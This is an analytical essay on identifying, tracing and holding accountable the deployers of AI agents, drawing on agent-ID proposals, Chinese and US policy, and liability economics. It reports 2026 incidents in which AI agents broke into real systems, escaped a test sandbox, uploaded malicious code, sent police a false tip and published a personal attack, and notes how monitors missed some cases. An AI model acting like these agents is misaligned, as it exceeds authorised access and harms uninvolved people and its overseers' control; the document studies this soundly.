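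Suppose 10,000 customers used the faulty model over 60 days, and 50 of their agents broke into something, spread evenly over that period. If the provider keeps logs for 30 days, it can search them for failed logins followed by suspicious activity and, at best, identify the 25 customers whose incidents were recent. The other 25 could be any of the 10,000, so the provider's only option is to write to all of them, describe the fault and ask them to check what their agents did. Contact records are most useful for the period that the logs no longer cover.

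A warning can still fail to reach the people it concerns. If the provider's customer is a software firm, that firm has to pass the warning on to its own users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to look for direct and indirect connections to the two withdrawn models, including aliases and fallback settings, which suggests that many wouldn't know offhand which of their tools used them. It also recommended recording when access stopped and which model replaced the old one. Similar records of which model did which job would let a deployer who receives a warning work out whether it applies to her.

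None of this requires checking passports. A provider can confirm an email address in a minute, ask customers to update it once a year, and require resellers to keep their own contact lists. Verified business details are a useful backup because the provider can call the company's registered office if an email bounces or goes unanswered. People who downloaded an open-weight model may not be on any contact list, and nobody can switch off their copies.

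## Identity records attached to the AI agent

The supplier can't use account records and session logs until it finds the provider that holds them. Another approach is to attach a record to the agent itself, which the agent presents when it arrives at a website, much as a lorry carries a number plate.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which Alan Chan and seven co-authors published in January 2025, divides an agent's identity record into identity binding, certification and an agent ID. The idea goes back to two 2024 papers by Chan and various colleagues. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposed identifiers as one of three ways to keep track of agents, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* then described what an identifier could contain.

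Identity binding means verifying a legal identity and linking it to an agent or to what the agent does. An agent can be linked to several identities, such as the employee who set the task, her company and an insurer that has agreed to cover the damage. None of these has to be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the names and release them only under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

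Certification covers claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use, how much autonomy its deployer has authorised and how it handles sensitive data. Each claim needs an issuer, a way for others to check it and a way for the issuer to withdraw it. Websites already use a simple version, a certificate that lets a browser check who controls a domain.

An agent ID is a unique identifier for one instance of an agent, meaning one running copy with its own user, history, memory and tools. It can also carry the certificates and the link to a legal identity. It identifies the instance rather than the model because two bookkeepers may use the same model very differently, one letting it read invoices and the other letting it pay them. An agent ID could connect an agent's actions across many services, whereas a login token identifies the agent at only one.

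### One visit to the supplier's portal

Here is an invented example of how the visit might have gone if the bookkeeper's agent had carried all this when it went to fetch her invoices.

1. Before the task starts, an identity service checks her passport and issues a signed statement that a verified person is behind the agent, without naming her. The provider signs a statement of the model and version. The bookkeeper's software adds the permissions she chose: read the invoices of one account, change nothing, stop at midnight.
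2. The agent's software sends the ID and the statements to the portal. To prove that the ID isn't a copy, it also signs a random number from the portal with a secret key.
3. The portal checks the signatures and looks up whether anyone has revoked the ID. It now knows which model it is dealing with and what the agent may do. It doesn't yet know the bookkeeper's name, although in this case it will find out when the agent enters her username.
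4. The portal stores the ID and each signed request, with the time.
5. The password fails, and the agent tries the password-reset page. A portal that had compared this request with the permissions could refuse it, since resetting a password is not reading an invoice. A portal that only stored the permissions would let the agent continue.

An investigator who arrived two months later could recover the following:

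| Question | Who vouches for the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and version? | The provider | With an open-weight model, there is only the deployer's word |
| Which permissions? | The deployer | Settings can differ from what she typed in the prompt |
| Whose authority? | The identity service | The person named may not be the one responsible |
| What did the agent do? | The portal | The log may miss anything done without the ID |

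The permission record helps the bookkeeper in a way that her passport check didn't. It shows that she authorised her agent to read one account, and it can survive after the provider has deleted its logs because the supplier holds it. It doesn't fully clear her, because she could have chosen modest permissions and still typed "get the competitor's invoices too". If she had switched on every permission, the record would count against her.

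The model version may be worth more than the name. Imagine that fifty suppliers report break-ins in one month, each by a different customer's agent. With only the names, investigators have fifty apparently unrelated suspects. Now suppose the records show that 45 of the agents ran the same model version, and that this version makes a tenth of all agent visits. Its break-in rate is then

$$\frac{45/0.10}{5/0.90} = 81$$

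times the rate for all other models together. Perhaps its customers do riskier work, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of this size, and the developer would have good reason to examine the model before anyone sued a bookkeeper.

### Traceable without being public

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system in China that is meant to stop agents with identity records from revealing their users to every website they visit. The paper contains no data from real use, because it dates from July 2026, before the system's public launch, which its operators had planned for the third quarter of that year. Its authors work for organisations involved in the system, and the first author runs a company that owns part of the joint venture operating it.

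The system divides the record between two government bodies. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, knows who the person is. The State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under the national economic planning agency, knows which agents belong to that person but not who he or she is. If the bookkeeper lived in China, she would register like this:

1. She opens SIC's app, which sends her to the ministry's identity service. The service checks her face and her identity.
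2. The ministry tells SIC that she is a real person and gives it a reference number in place of her name. SIC always gets the same number for her, but any other organisation would get a different one, so they can't use it to combine their files.
3. She installs SIC's connector, a piece of software that runs alongside the agent on her own computer or cloud account. The agent has a private key for signing and a public key with which others can check its signatures. SIC files the public key under her reference number.
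4. SIC issues a credential showing that a verified person is behind the agent. The credential contains neither her name nor the reference number.
5. Whenever the agent calls a service that demands credentials, it presents a fresh proof that it holds one. The service checks the proof and keeps a copy.

Companies go through a similar process, except that the state's register of organisations takes the ministry's place.

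To trace an agent to a person, a legal authority first compels SIC to hand over the agent's reference number, then separately compels the ministry to reveal whose number it is. Only the legal authority sees both records, and stealing either database alone would not link agents to people. Websites do not hold people's names, so they cannot leak or sell them.

He and colleagues call this arrangement split-knowledge binding and acknowledge its limits. Both bodies belong to the same state, and only law and policy stop the authorities from improperly compelling both. The system doesn't notify people when someone traces them. Each body can log its own step, but currently no overseer can combine the two logs to check a whole trace. They concede that a cryptographic scheme, in which several parties must each contribute a key before anyone can recover a name, would resist abuse better. They consider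 the split design defensible only where courts really constrain the authorities, and they decline to judge whether courts do so in China.

Even so, the design shows that traceability and public identification are separate choices. A country with stronger courts could copy the split and put one half outside the government. Because the connector runs on the user's own machine, the method can also cover open-weight models, which have no provider log to search.

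Because of this privacy, a victim such as a supplier who has only the agent's identifier can't find out whose agent it was without starting a legal process. He and colleagues accept this, because the companies that the system is meant to keep out could also use a private route to the name. That is reasonable if the user is a fraudster who would ignore a phone call anyway, but less convincing for an accident, since an innocent bookkeeper would want to hear from the supplier that afternoon. The agent's public identifier does lead to an internet address, but a message sent there might reach only the agent that caused the trouble. A complaints mailbox that forwarded messages to the registered person without revealing her name would probably solve most of this. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* leaves open whether someone who has an agent's identifier should be allowed to contact the agent.

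The paper also acknowledges a problem with what it calls straw principals. A criminal can pay, pressure or trick a real person into registering agents, or steal that person's identity. The records are then genuine, but tracing them leads to the wrong person. Since the ministry verifies each person only once, one recruit can register any number of agents. The paper predicts a black market in verified people, because earlier real-name rules for online accounts produced one.

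An honest deployer has no reason to hire a straw, someone whose identity is recorded in place of the deployer's, so this is mostly a problem of misuse. But a straw can be innocent. A victim of identity theft may face questions about an agent she has never heard of, and the official record will support the accusation. He et al. distinguish a definite legal person, whom tracing can find, from a responsible one, whom it may take further investigation to identify. That distinction applies equally to a bookkeeper whose agent misbehaved on its own.

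### What regulators had adopted by late 2026

China had gone furthest towards attaching identity records to AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates guidelines that three government bodies issued on 8 May 2026. The guidelines propose exploring registration platforms that would give agents digital identities and hold information about their developers and compliance certificates. For important uses, they also propose exploring ways to make an agent's behaviour traceable.

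Seven national standards documents on connecting agents followed in June. According to *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, a registration provider verifies an agent, then gives it an account, credentials and a unique identity code. The provider can later suspend or revoke the registration. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact. In July, *Issuing ID Cards to “AI”!* (2026), from the state broadcaster's CCTV News, reported that agents in key industries had received the first 2,000 or so codes.

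The documents are guidance so far. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that the standards agency plans to make the identity-code rules mandatory after pilot tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, opened a trial identity network for agents to outside applicants in October, according to Securities Times's *CAICT's Agent Identifier and Identity Network Opens to the Public*.

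The United States was still consulting on agent identity. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November talk, reports that the draft received more than 600 formal responses and mentions a planned project to demonstrate how agents could identify themselves. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI, for "Super Intelligence", is its term for AI), still describes the project as potential and invites comments on whether a demonstration would be the best way to help.

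NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* explains why this is urgent. People often give agents their own passwords, as the bookkeeper did, so a website may be unable to tell the agent from its user. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, linked to the person or system operating them. Companies can do much of this for their own agents with existing standards for delegating access. This is harder for consumers' agents, because businesses have little control over how the agents that visit them identify themselves, and work on suitable credentials is at an early stage.

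There is little evidence yet on whether any of this reduces harm. In November 2025 the International AI Safety Report, an expert review supported by many governments, judged that it was too early to assess such frameworks. The Chinese figures since then cover codes issued, not accidents traced or prevented. He and his colleagues have promised to report how much misuse they observe after the launch and how often anyone uses the tracing mechanism, as far as government rules on data allow. They warn that a count of zero could mean either that the system deters people or that hardly anyone uses it yet.

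### A valid ID on an unsafe agent

An identifier shows which agent acted, and perhaps for whom, but it is not evidence that the agent is safe. The bookkeeper's agent could have had a valid ID and still broken into the portal. A verified identity may even make people trust an agent more than they should. Checking who registered an agent does little to predict what it will do when a password fails, yet the Chinese industry ministry expects its standards to help users recognise an agent's "trust level".

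Certification is supposed to fill this gap. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* recommends that certificates contain only claims that someone can feasibly know, and warns that it may be difficult to say anything useful about whether an agent will ever break a safety rule. It cites the precedent of TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. This was probably because bad sites had the most to gain from a seal.

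More modest certificates could still be useful. An auditor can check whether an agent has access to a payment tool, but not whether it is aligned. A portal could act on checkable claims, for example by refusing any agent that can send files to outside addresses. The portal's rule would then provide the protection, and the certificate would let the portal apply it.

### Sub-agents

Agents can start other agents. A bookkeeper with five hundred suppliers might use one agent that starts five hundred sub-agents, each running for a minute. An ID could link them all to the original agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes this as one of the main advantages of IDs over login tokens. But someone has to decide whether each sub-agent needs its own ID.

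In the system that He and colleagues describe, sub-agents that share their parent's connector also share its key. The bookkeeper doesn't have to register five hundred sub-agents, but their signatures are all identical to the parent's. Tracing still reaches the right person, which may be enough for a compensation claim but not for an engineer to find out why one sub-agent in five hundred broke into a portal, especially if the parent had given different jobs to different models. The Chinese standards are stricter on paper, with one code for each agent, although registering a program that runs for a minute seems impractical.

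A better solution may be for the parent to issue each sub-agent a short-lived credential that names the parent and grants fewer permissions than the parent has. NIST's post mentions draft standards that would carry authorisation along a chain of agents and narrow it at each step. If the sub-agent sent to one supplier could read only that supplier's invoices, an accident would do less damage, and the record would show which sub-agent caused it.

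### Agents that don't present their ID

The most serious objection is that an agent doing something it shouldn't may not present its credentials, even if it has no plan to hide. The bookkeeper's agent might show its ID at the login page, fail to get in, and then open the password-reset page without showing it, because that page doesn't ask for ID. The record would cover the harmless part of the visit and miss the break-in. He and colleagues acknowledge that when an agent causes harm outside the credentialed channel, investigators must rely on conventional evidence. Registration in their system is also voluntary under present law.

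Services could refuse agents without credentials. This works well for a service that deals only with agents or has a separate entrance for them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes such entrances, called agent channels, and suggests attracting agents to them with simpler pages and higher request limits. Refusing agents without credentials is much harder for a site that also serves people. People forget their passwords, so the site needs a reset page they can use, and tests meant to tell humans from machines are unreliable. Ordinary programs also visit websites, and they have no IDs either.

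A refusal also works only on the routes the service meant to control. If the reset page has a flaw that lets visitors skip a check, an agent may be able to skip the ID check the same way. The rule would still limit what an agent without credentials could do by normal means, and it would stop agents that hadn't been set up properly.

Another reply is that the deployer's network could attach the ID to every outgoing request, whatever the agent does, and block any traffic that takes another route. He and colleagues say their connector ensures that no agent can bypass the identity layer, but that is true only if the connector controls every route out of the user's machine. A careful company could arrange this with a firewall, but a bookkeeper who installed the agent on her laptop probably wouldn't, and an agent with full control of the laptop might be able to undo that setup. The ID is more reliable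 if the software that attaches it runs somewhere the agent can't reach.

Even then, a valid signature on a request is strong evidence only that someone or something used the agent's key. It does not prove that the bookkeeper wanted the break-in, because an agent hijacked by a planted instruction also produces valid signatures, as does a thief who has copied the key. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that attackers could also use IDs to pick out valuable agents and find the websites those agents visit most, where a planted instruction would reach them.

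## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about identification

The bookkeeper's break-in is hypothetical, but in 2026 AI agents got into real websites and servers while doing work that nobody meant to be harmful. Enough dates are public to see which steps took up the time before the victims found out, and whether having a verified customer name would have shortened the delay.

### The Medicare statistics portal

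An OpenAI research team had asked an internal agent, which ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research spending on medicine. The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

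- 19 June: Between about 4 and 5 am, the agent breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data.
- 12 August: By this date, at most 54 days later, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach. It found it by searching back through billions of the company's own evaluation and training runs.
- 10 September: After 83 days, OpenAI emails Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public.
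- 11 September: The agency's security staff find the email in a daily sweep of that inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: After a weekend and two days of checks, they confirm that the flaw exists.
- 19 September: Nine days after the email, the news reaches the Prime Minister's office.

The Prime Minister told the public on 24 September and ordered a review of how Australia responds to such incidents.

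Of the 92 days before his office heard of the breach, up to 54 passed before OpenAI recorded it, at least 29 more passed before OpenAI sent the email, and the last nine passed inside the Australian government. No one who knew about the breach had to ask whose agent it was. OpenAI was running its own agent, so an identity check would have meant OpenAI verifying its own identity.

An ID on the agent wouldn't have helped much either. It would have left a better entry in the portal's log, but Services Australia didn't know there was anything to look for. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes the security researcher Ax Sharma, who thought the main lesson was how long both sides took to notice. He argued that if OpenAI couldn't see its own agent attacking someone in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either unless they monitor their agents as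 they run.

The last nine days did involve a problem with contacting the victim. OpenAI knew which agency to write to but used a general inbox, and its email described a "security vulnerability", which may be why the staff first tested whether the flaw was real. KYC rules give a company contact details only for its customers, so they would not tell it whom to call at an agency that has never been one.

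### The intruder at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, detected a break-in with its own AI-based system and started an investigation. The intruder was a group of agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test. SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* reports that OpenAI had discovered the problem independently, and that the two security teams then got in touch. Hugging Face announced the breach the week before OpenAI said publicly, on 21 July, that its agents were responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted five days.

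This is the only incident from a developer's own tests in which the victim is known to have searched for an intruder it couldn't identify. Checking customers would not have helped, because no customer was involved. Hugging Face needed a way to connect the traces on its servers to the company running the model. The marker protocol of Chocron and colleagues would let a victim send such traces to every large provider at once, which might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner. Instead, Hugging Face depended on OpenAI noticing and getting in touch. If the provider had noticed nothing or chosen to keep quiet, the search could have taken much longer.

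### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its review on 23 July, examined 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day. In each one, Anthropic had told a Claude model to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network that was supposed to have no internet access. The test environment, built by an outside partner called Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

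The earliest incidents dated from April, so nobody had noticed them for 85 to 114 days. Anthropic had held the records throughout but had not searched them for incidents of this kind. The search took two days.

Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not detected anything, and three days later it was still trying to reach the third. As in the Medicare case, everyone concerned knew who had run the agent, and the difficulty was reaching the victim.

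The quick search also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of runs the search had left out, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was to investigate the incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

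In its first report, Anthropic described the July cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment. After a longer analysis, it withdrew that judgement in its report of 9 September and concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. If that conclusion is right, these are cases of misaligned AI with a well-meaning user, and the accidental internet connection is only part of the explanation.

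An identity check would have stopped none of the three July incidents, but tests in the September report showed that other controls would have. The classifiers that ship with Anthropic's public Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and the automated check in the company's coding agent would have blocked two. A newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed one, because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitor, like the model, treated this as true.

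A rule about competence might have done better, because none of Anthropic's prompts told the model which systems were in scope. When researchers replayed parts of one incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet became unambiguous. The missing scope is also a problem for supporters of deployer licences, because Anthropic is a leading AI developer and would presumably pass any licensing exam.

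One of the July incidents involved an identity check, but at a different company. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so that it was online. The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account. It spent a long time trying and failing to get a phone number to register an address, and eventually found a free email provider that let it sign up. A stricter check by PyPI or the email provider might have prevented the upload, because in this case the applicant was the agent itself, which had no identity documents.

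### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers milder behaviour. In the most publicised case, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but did not mention submitting forms. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip in which it claimed to recall someone matching the description, although the page contained no description.

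Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police department heard about it on 7 October, after 81 days, though a note on Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip before then. They then found it among the spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

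The model had left the name and contact fields blank. Requiring a verified name would have kept the tip out, but also frightened witnesses, who are the reason for allowing anonymous tips. The department complained that an AI system had presented an invention as though it came from a person who knew something. A label showing that software had filled in the form would have answered that complaint without naming anybody. This supports the identity records that an agent could carry, specifically the part that identifies it as an AI agent rather than the part that links it to a person's passport.

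Some of the other October cases look much more like the bookkeeper's. One of Anthropic's researchers was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project that needed data from a US state agency. The agency charged a fee for the data, but the model took an access token from its public dashboard and queried the database without paying. Another model couldn't reach a scientific tool on a university's website, so it exploited a flaw to run commands on the server. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction that blocks its task instead of stopping. It describes the real-world impact as minimal. But unlike the hacking exercises, these were ordinary tasks, and the researcher had done nothing wrong.

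### When someone outside the developer runs the agent

In all the cases so far, the developer was also the deployer. The two were separate when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI itself reported the behaviour on 4 August.

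AISI, a government institute that tests AI for dangerous abilities, is about as well vetted as a customer can be. It was the customer in all 43 runs, so its identity could not distinguish the nine runs that went wrong from the 34 that didn't. The choice of model makes more difference. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while two newer models did so in roughly 30%. A simulation may not predict behaviour on the real internet, but a gap that large is worth knowing about before vetting customers.

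Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, which is a form of user vetting. Nobody doubted who the partners were, so the vetting will be useful only to the extent that it examines how they isolate and monitor their tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that a misconfiguration had put Anthropic's own tests online in one set of incidents, whereas in the other AISI had chosen to give the model internet access. AISI no longer does so as standard.

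A case from February 2026 is the best evidence on the other side, because nobody knew who was responsible. An agent running on OpenClaw, a program for setting up AI agents, submitted a small code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it because the project requires a human in the loop for new code and had reserved this task for beginners. The agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking him personally, and replied to the rejection with a link to the post (Willison 2026, in a note on *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

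Shambaugh therefore learned of the harm almost immediately, unlike in Canberra and Philadelphia, but he had no person to hold responsible. Some days later, he wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent was still active on GitHub, where it had submitted the code, and that nobody had claimed it. He described the situation as "zero traceability" and hoped someone would plot the times of day when the account was active, for clues about how it operated. He titled a later post *The Operator Came Forward*, but a less willing operator might have stayed hidden.

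Shambaugh considered two explanations. Someone might have told the agent to write the attack, or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Alternatively, the agent might have decided to write it without being told. A text file defines an OpenClaw agent's personality, with default lines such as "have opinions", and both the owner and the agent can edit it. An agent that began as a helpful coding specialist could have treated the rejection as an attack on its purpose.

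He thought the difference hardly mattered, because the harm to him was the same and the agent had been willing either way. One of his readers objected that it was very important who had done it. The reader was right about responsibility, because the first explanation describes misuse and the second a misaligned agent with a careless owner. Nobody could settle the question from the blog post alone. That would take the owner's prompts and the edit history of the personality file, and someone has to find the owner before asking for them. Identification can therefore have a value that the developers' cases don't show, because it can be the only way to find out whether the user was innocent.

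Whether an identity check would have produced a name depends on who ran the check. If the agent used a hosted model, the provider had a customer account, but Shambaugh would have had to work out which provider to ask. If it used an open-weight model on its owner's computer, there was no provider. GitHub was better placed because the account that submitted the code was public, and a verified identity behind it would have given him someone to contact.

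### The delays compared

The table gives the time from each harmful act until someone discovered it and until the victim knew about it. Where only the month of the act is known, the table gives a range or a minimum.

| Case | Who ran the agent | Who found the harm | Until discovery | Until the victim knew | What checking the customer's identity would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI | OpenAI | At most 54 days | 83 days to the email, 84 until staff read it | Nothing |
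| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Hugging Face, and OpenAI separately | Unclear | Found it itself | Nothing; the victim needed a link to the provider |
| Anthropic's tests, earliest cases from April | Anthropic | Anthropic | 85 to 114 days | 3 days more, for the two victims it reached | Nothing |
| Anthropic's tests, January | Anthropic | Anthropic | At least 182 days | By 9 September | Nothing |
| Philadelphia police, July | Anthropic | Anthropic | 72 days | 81 days | Nothing |
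| AISI's tests | AISI | AISI | Unclear | Unclear | Nothing; Anthropic knew AISI |
| Attack on Shambaugh, February | Unknown at first | Shambaugh | Almost none | Found it himself | Perhaps a name, if GitHub or the provider had checked |

Where developers ran the agents themselves, the failures were in detection and, in some cases, prompt disclosure, not in identifying a customer. After discovering the harm, Anthropic took three days to contact the victims of its hacking tests and nine days to tell the Philadelphia police, and OpenAI took at least 29 days to write to Services Australia. Bot Mutiny reports that Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says that the model stopped each time.

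### Why most known cases come from developers

Cases in which the deployer is unknown are harder to discover, so the table doesn't show that names rarely matter. Five of its seven rows concern a developer's own agents, and in four of those only the developer found the harm, by reading its own records. A developer that finds a case this way already knows who the deployer is. When the deployer is unknown, the case has to be discovered some other way, usually because a victim notices, and most victims in the table noticed nothing.

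An invented example shows how much this could skew the known cases. Suppose AI agents commit 1,000 harmful acts in a year that nobody ordered, 100 in developers' own tests and 900 while working for customers. Developers keep and search their test records, so they find half of their 100 cases, or 50. Only 1% of the 900 customer cases, or 9, ever become known as the work of an AI agent. Developers' tests then account for 50 of the 59 known cases, or 85%, but only 10% of all the harmful acts. Anyone who studied those 59 cases would find that the responsible party was almost always known, but would learn nothing about the 891 customer cases never identified as the work of an AI agent.

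OpenAI searched evaluation and training runs. The sources Anthropic lists for the 481 million transcripts it searched are mostly internal, such as its security researchers' work, evaluations and training environments. Neither company has described a comparable search of its customers' sessions.

Such a search would often come too late for agents run by customers, because both companies normally delete the relevant logs after about 30 days. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip after 72 days, its April incidents after at least 85 days and its January incident after at least 182 days. OpenAI may have taken 54 days to find the Medicare breach. If customers had run those agents and no alarm had gone off at the time, the evidence would probably have been gone, except possibly in the Medicare case.

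The bias could also run in the other direction, because developers often test models with the safeguards off and tell them to carry out attacks, so their runs may go wrong more often than a customer's would. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its hacking tests unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for a cyberattack and more safeguards are in place. That is plausible for the worst incidents but less convincing for persistence, which turned up in a statistics project. Anthropic's own figures for its coding agent also include severe actions that users had not asked for.

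Publicity also filters which incidents we know about. Shambaugh's case became known because the agent attacked a named person in public, and he could write about it for a large audience. If the same agent had quietly copied a small firm's customer list, the firm might never have noticed, or might have blamed an ordinary hacker. Nearly all the developers' cases are public because the developers chose to publish them. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosures but said they underlined the need for independent verification.

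That leaves two cases with an outside deployer. AISI is an expert tester that examined its own runs and reported what it saw. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh was anonymous and, at best, inattentive. Most customers are probably unlike either. A provider could learn about them by searching a random sample of customers' sessions before the logs expire. It could then publish how many sessions contained a harmful act that nobody had ordered, and how often the account details were enough to reach the customer.

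## Holding innocent users and deployers responsible

Once a victim knows who deployed an agent, the usual next step is to ask that person for money. Supporters of identity checks hope that this also changes how everyone else behaves, because deployers who expect to pay for their agents' damage will take more care. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Someone could have taken a precaution that made the harm less likely.
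2. The prospect of paying for the harm makes that precaution worth taking.
3. A court can make someone pay only if the victim can identify them.
4. Identity checks make them identifiable.

None of the premises involves intent, so the argument might apply to innocent users too. Road accident law relies on similar reasoning. A driver who injures a cyclist seldom meant to, but expecting to pay for accidents gives drivers a reason to check their mirrors.

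### What a deployer gains from supervising

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and that supervision costing 10 cuts the chance to 4%. The expected loss falls from 100 to 40, so supervision is clearly worth buying. Whether a self-interested deployer buys it depends on q, the chance that someone identifies her after an accident. If she then has to pay for the full loss, she expects to pay 100q without supervision and 40q + 10 with it. She supervises only if

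$$60q > 10, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \tfrac{1}{6}$$

Below that threshold, the deployer does better to save the 10 and risk being found. Raising q from 10% to 30% would lead a careless deployer to take care.

Now suppose she owns only 100. A court can order her to pay 1,000, but it can't collect more than she has. Even if victims are certain to identify her (q = 1), supervision costs 10 and reduces what she expects to pay by only 6, from 10 to 4. Identity checks can't help because q is already at its maximum. Supervision would pay for itself only if she owned at least about 167, or about 333 if victims identified her only half the time.

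So far she pays for any harm her agent does, which lawyers call strict liability. Under a negligence rule, she pays only if she failed to take reasonable care. If a court counts supervision as reasonable care, supervising removes all of her liability instead of 60% of it, so she has a stronger reason to supervise.

| Rule | What supervision saves her | When she supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, she can afford the loss | 60q | q above 1 in 6 |
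| Negligence, she can afford the loss | 100q | q above 1 in 10 |
| Strict liability, she owns 100 | 6q | Never |
| Negligence, she owns 100 | 10q | She breaks even if identification is certain |
| Strict liability, with compulsory insurance for the full loss | 60q | q above 1 in 6 |

Insurance works because the insurer can pay the whole 1,000. If identification were certain and the insurer had no overheads, it would charge 100 to cover an unsupervised agent and 40 to cover a supervised one, so the deployer would save 60 by spending 10 on supervision. But a deployer who owns 100 wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, because she expects to lose only 10 without it and would pay 50 for the policy and supervision together. The law would have to require the policy, and the insurer would have to be able to check that she supervises. If it couldn't check, it would charge her the same either way,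 and she would have no reason to supervise.

Compulsory insurance can also let victims claim compensation without knowing who the user is. For example, the supplier whose portal the bookkeeper's agent broke into could claim from her insurer using just a policy number.

### Applying the argument to accidents

Liability is much more effective when deployers can buy a good precaution. The supervision in the example prevents six accidents in ten, but in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, human reviewers refused only 13.6% of them. If supervision were no better than that, it would save 13.6 in expected losses, and a deployer would pay 10 for it only if q were above about 74%. A deployer would pay the same for an automated block that caught 89% if q were above about 11%.

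When a person could not practicably have prevented the harm, holding them liable only moves the loss from one innocent party to another. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept this in *How to Count AIs*, a law article on identifying AI agents, writing that liability in such cases "may simply seem unfair, performative, and ineffective".

The second premise depends on what the deployer believes about the risk. Unlike a fraudster, who knows what he is planning, the bookkeeper may never have heard of an agent getting around a login page. If she thinks the chance of an accident is 1% and that supervision would cut it to 0.4%, supervision appears to save her 6, so she won't pay 10 for it even if a victim could easily find her. A warning from the provider about what its agents do when a password fails would probably change her behaviour more than a passport check would.

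As for the third premise, a victim does need someone to sue, but that could be the developer instead of the customer. A government could also charge providers a levy and compensate victims from a common fund, which would not require customers' names. But careful and careless deployers would face the same charge, so the levy would not make anyone more careful.

The fourth premise is weaker for honest customers than for dishonest ones. In the invented tracing example, an honest customer's account led to her with probability 0.8 without an identity check, and 0.9 would be a reasonable figure with one. If s is the chance that someone notices the harm and finds the right account, then q is 0.8s without the check and 0.9s with it. The check moves q across the 1-in-6 threshold only if s is between about 18.5% and 20.8%. Above that range, she supervises even without the check, and below it, she doesn't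 supervise even with it. Real deployers have different costs and risks, so a small rise in q would persuade a few of them to supervise, but better detection should persuade many more of the honest ones.

Arbel and colleagues have a good reply to this. Everyone who uses an agent knows they could be sued for what it does, so even people with no bad intentions would prefer that nobody could trace their agents. If that is right, the 0.8 holds only as long as lawsuits are rare. Once courts started awarding large sums, some honest customers would open accounts under a made-up name or a company with no assets, and verification would matter more. This is probably the best argument for identity checks on innocent users, though nobody seems to have measured how many would hide their identities.

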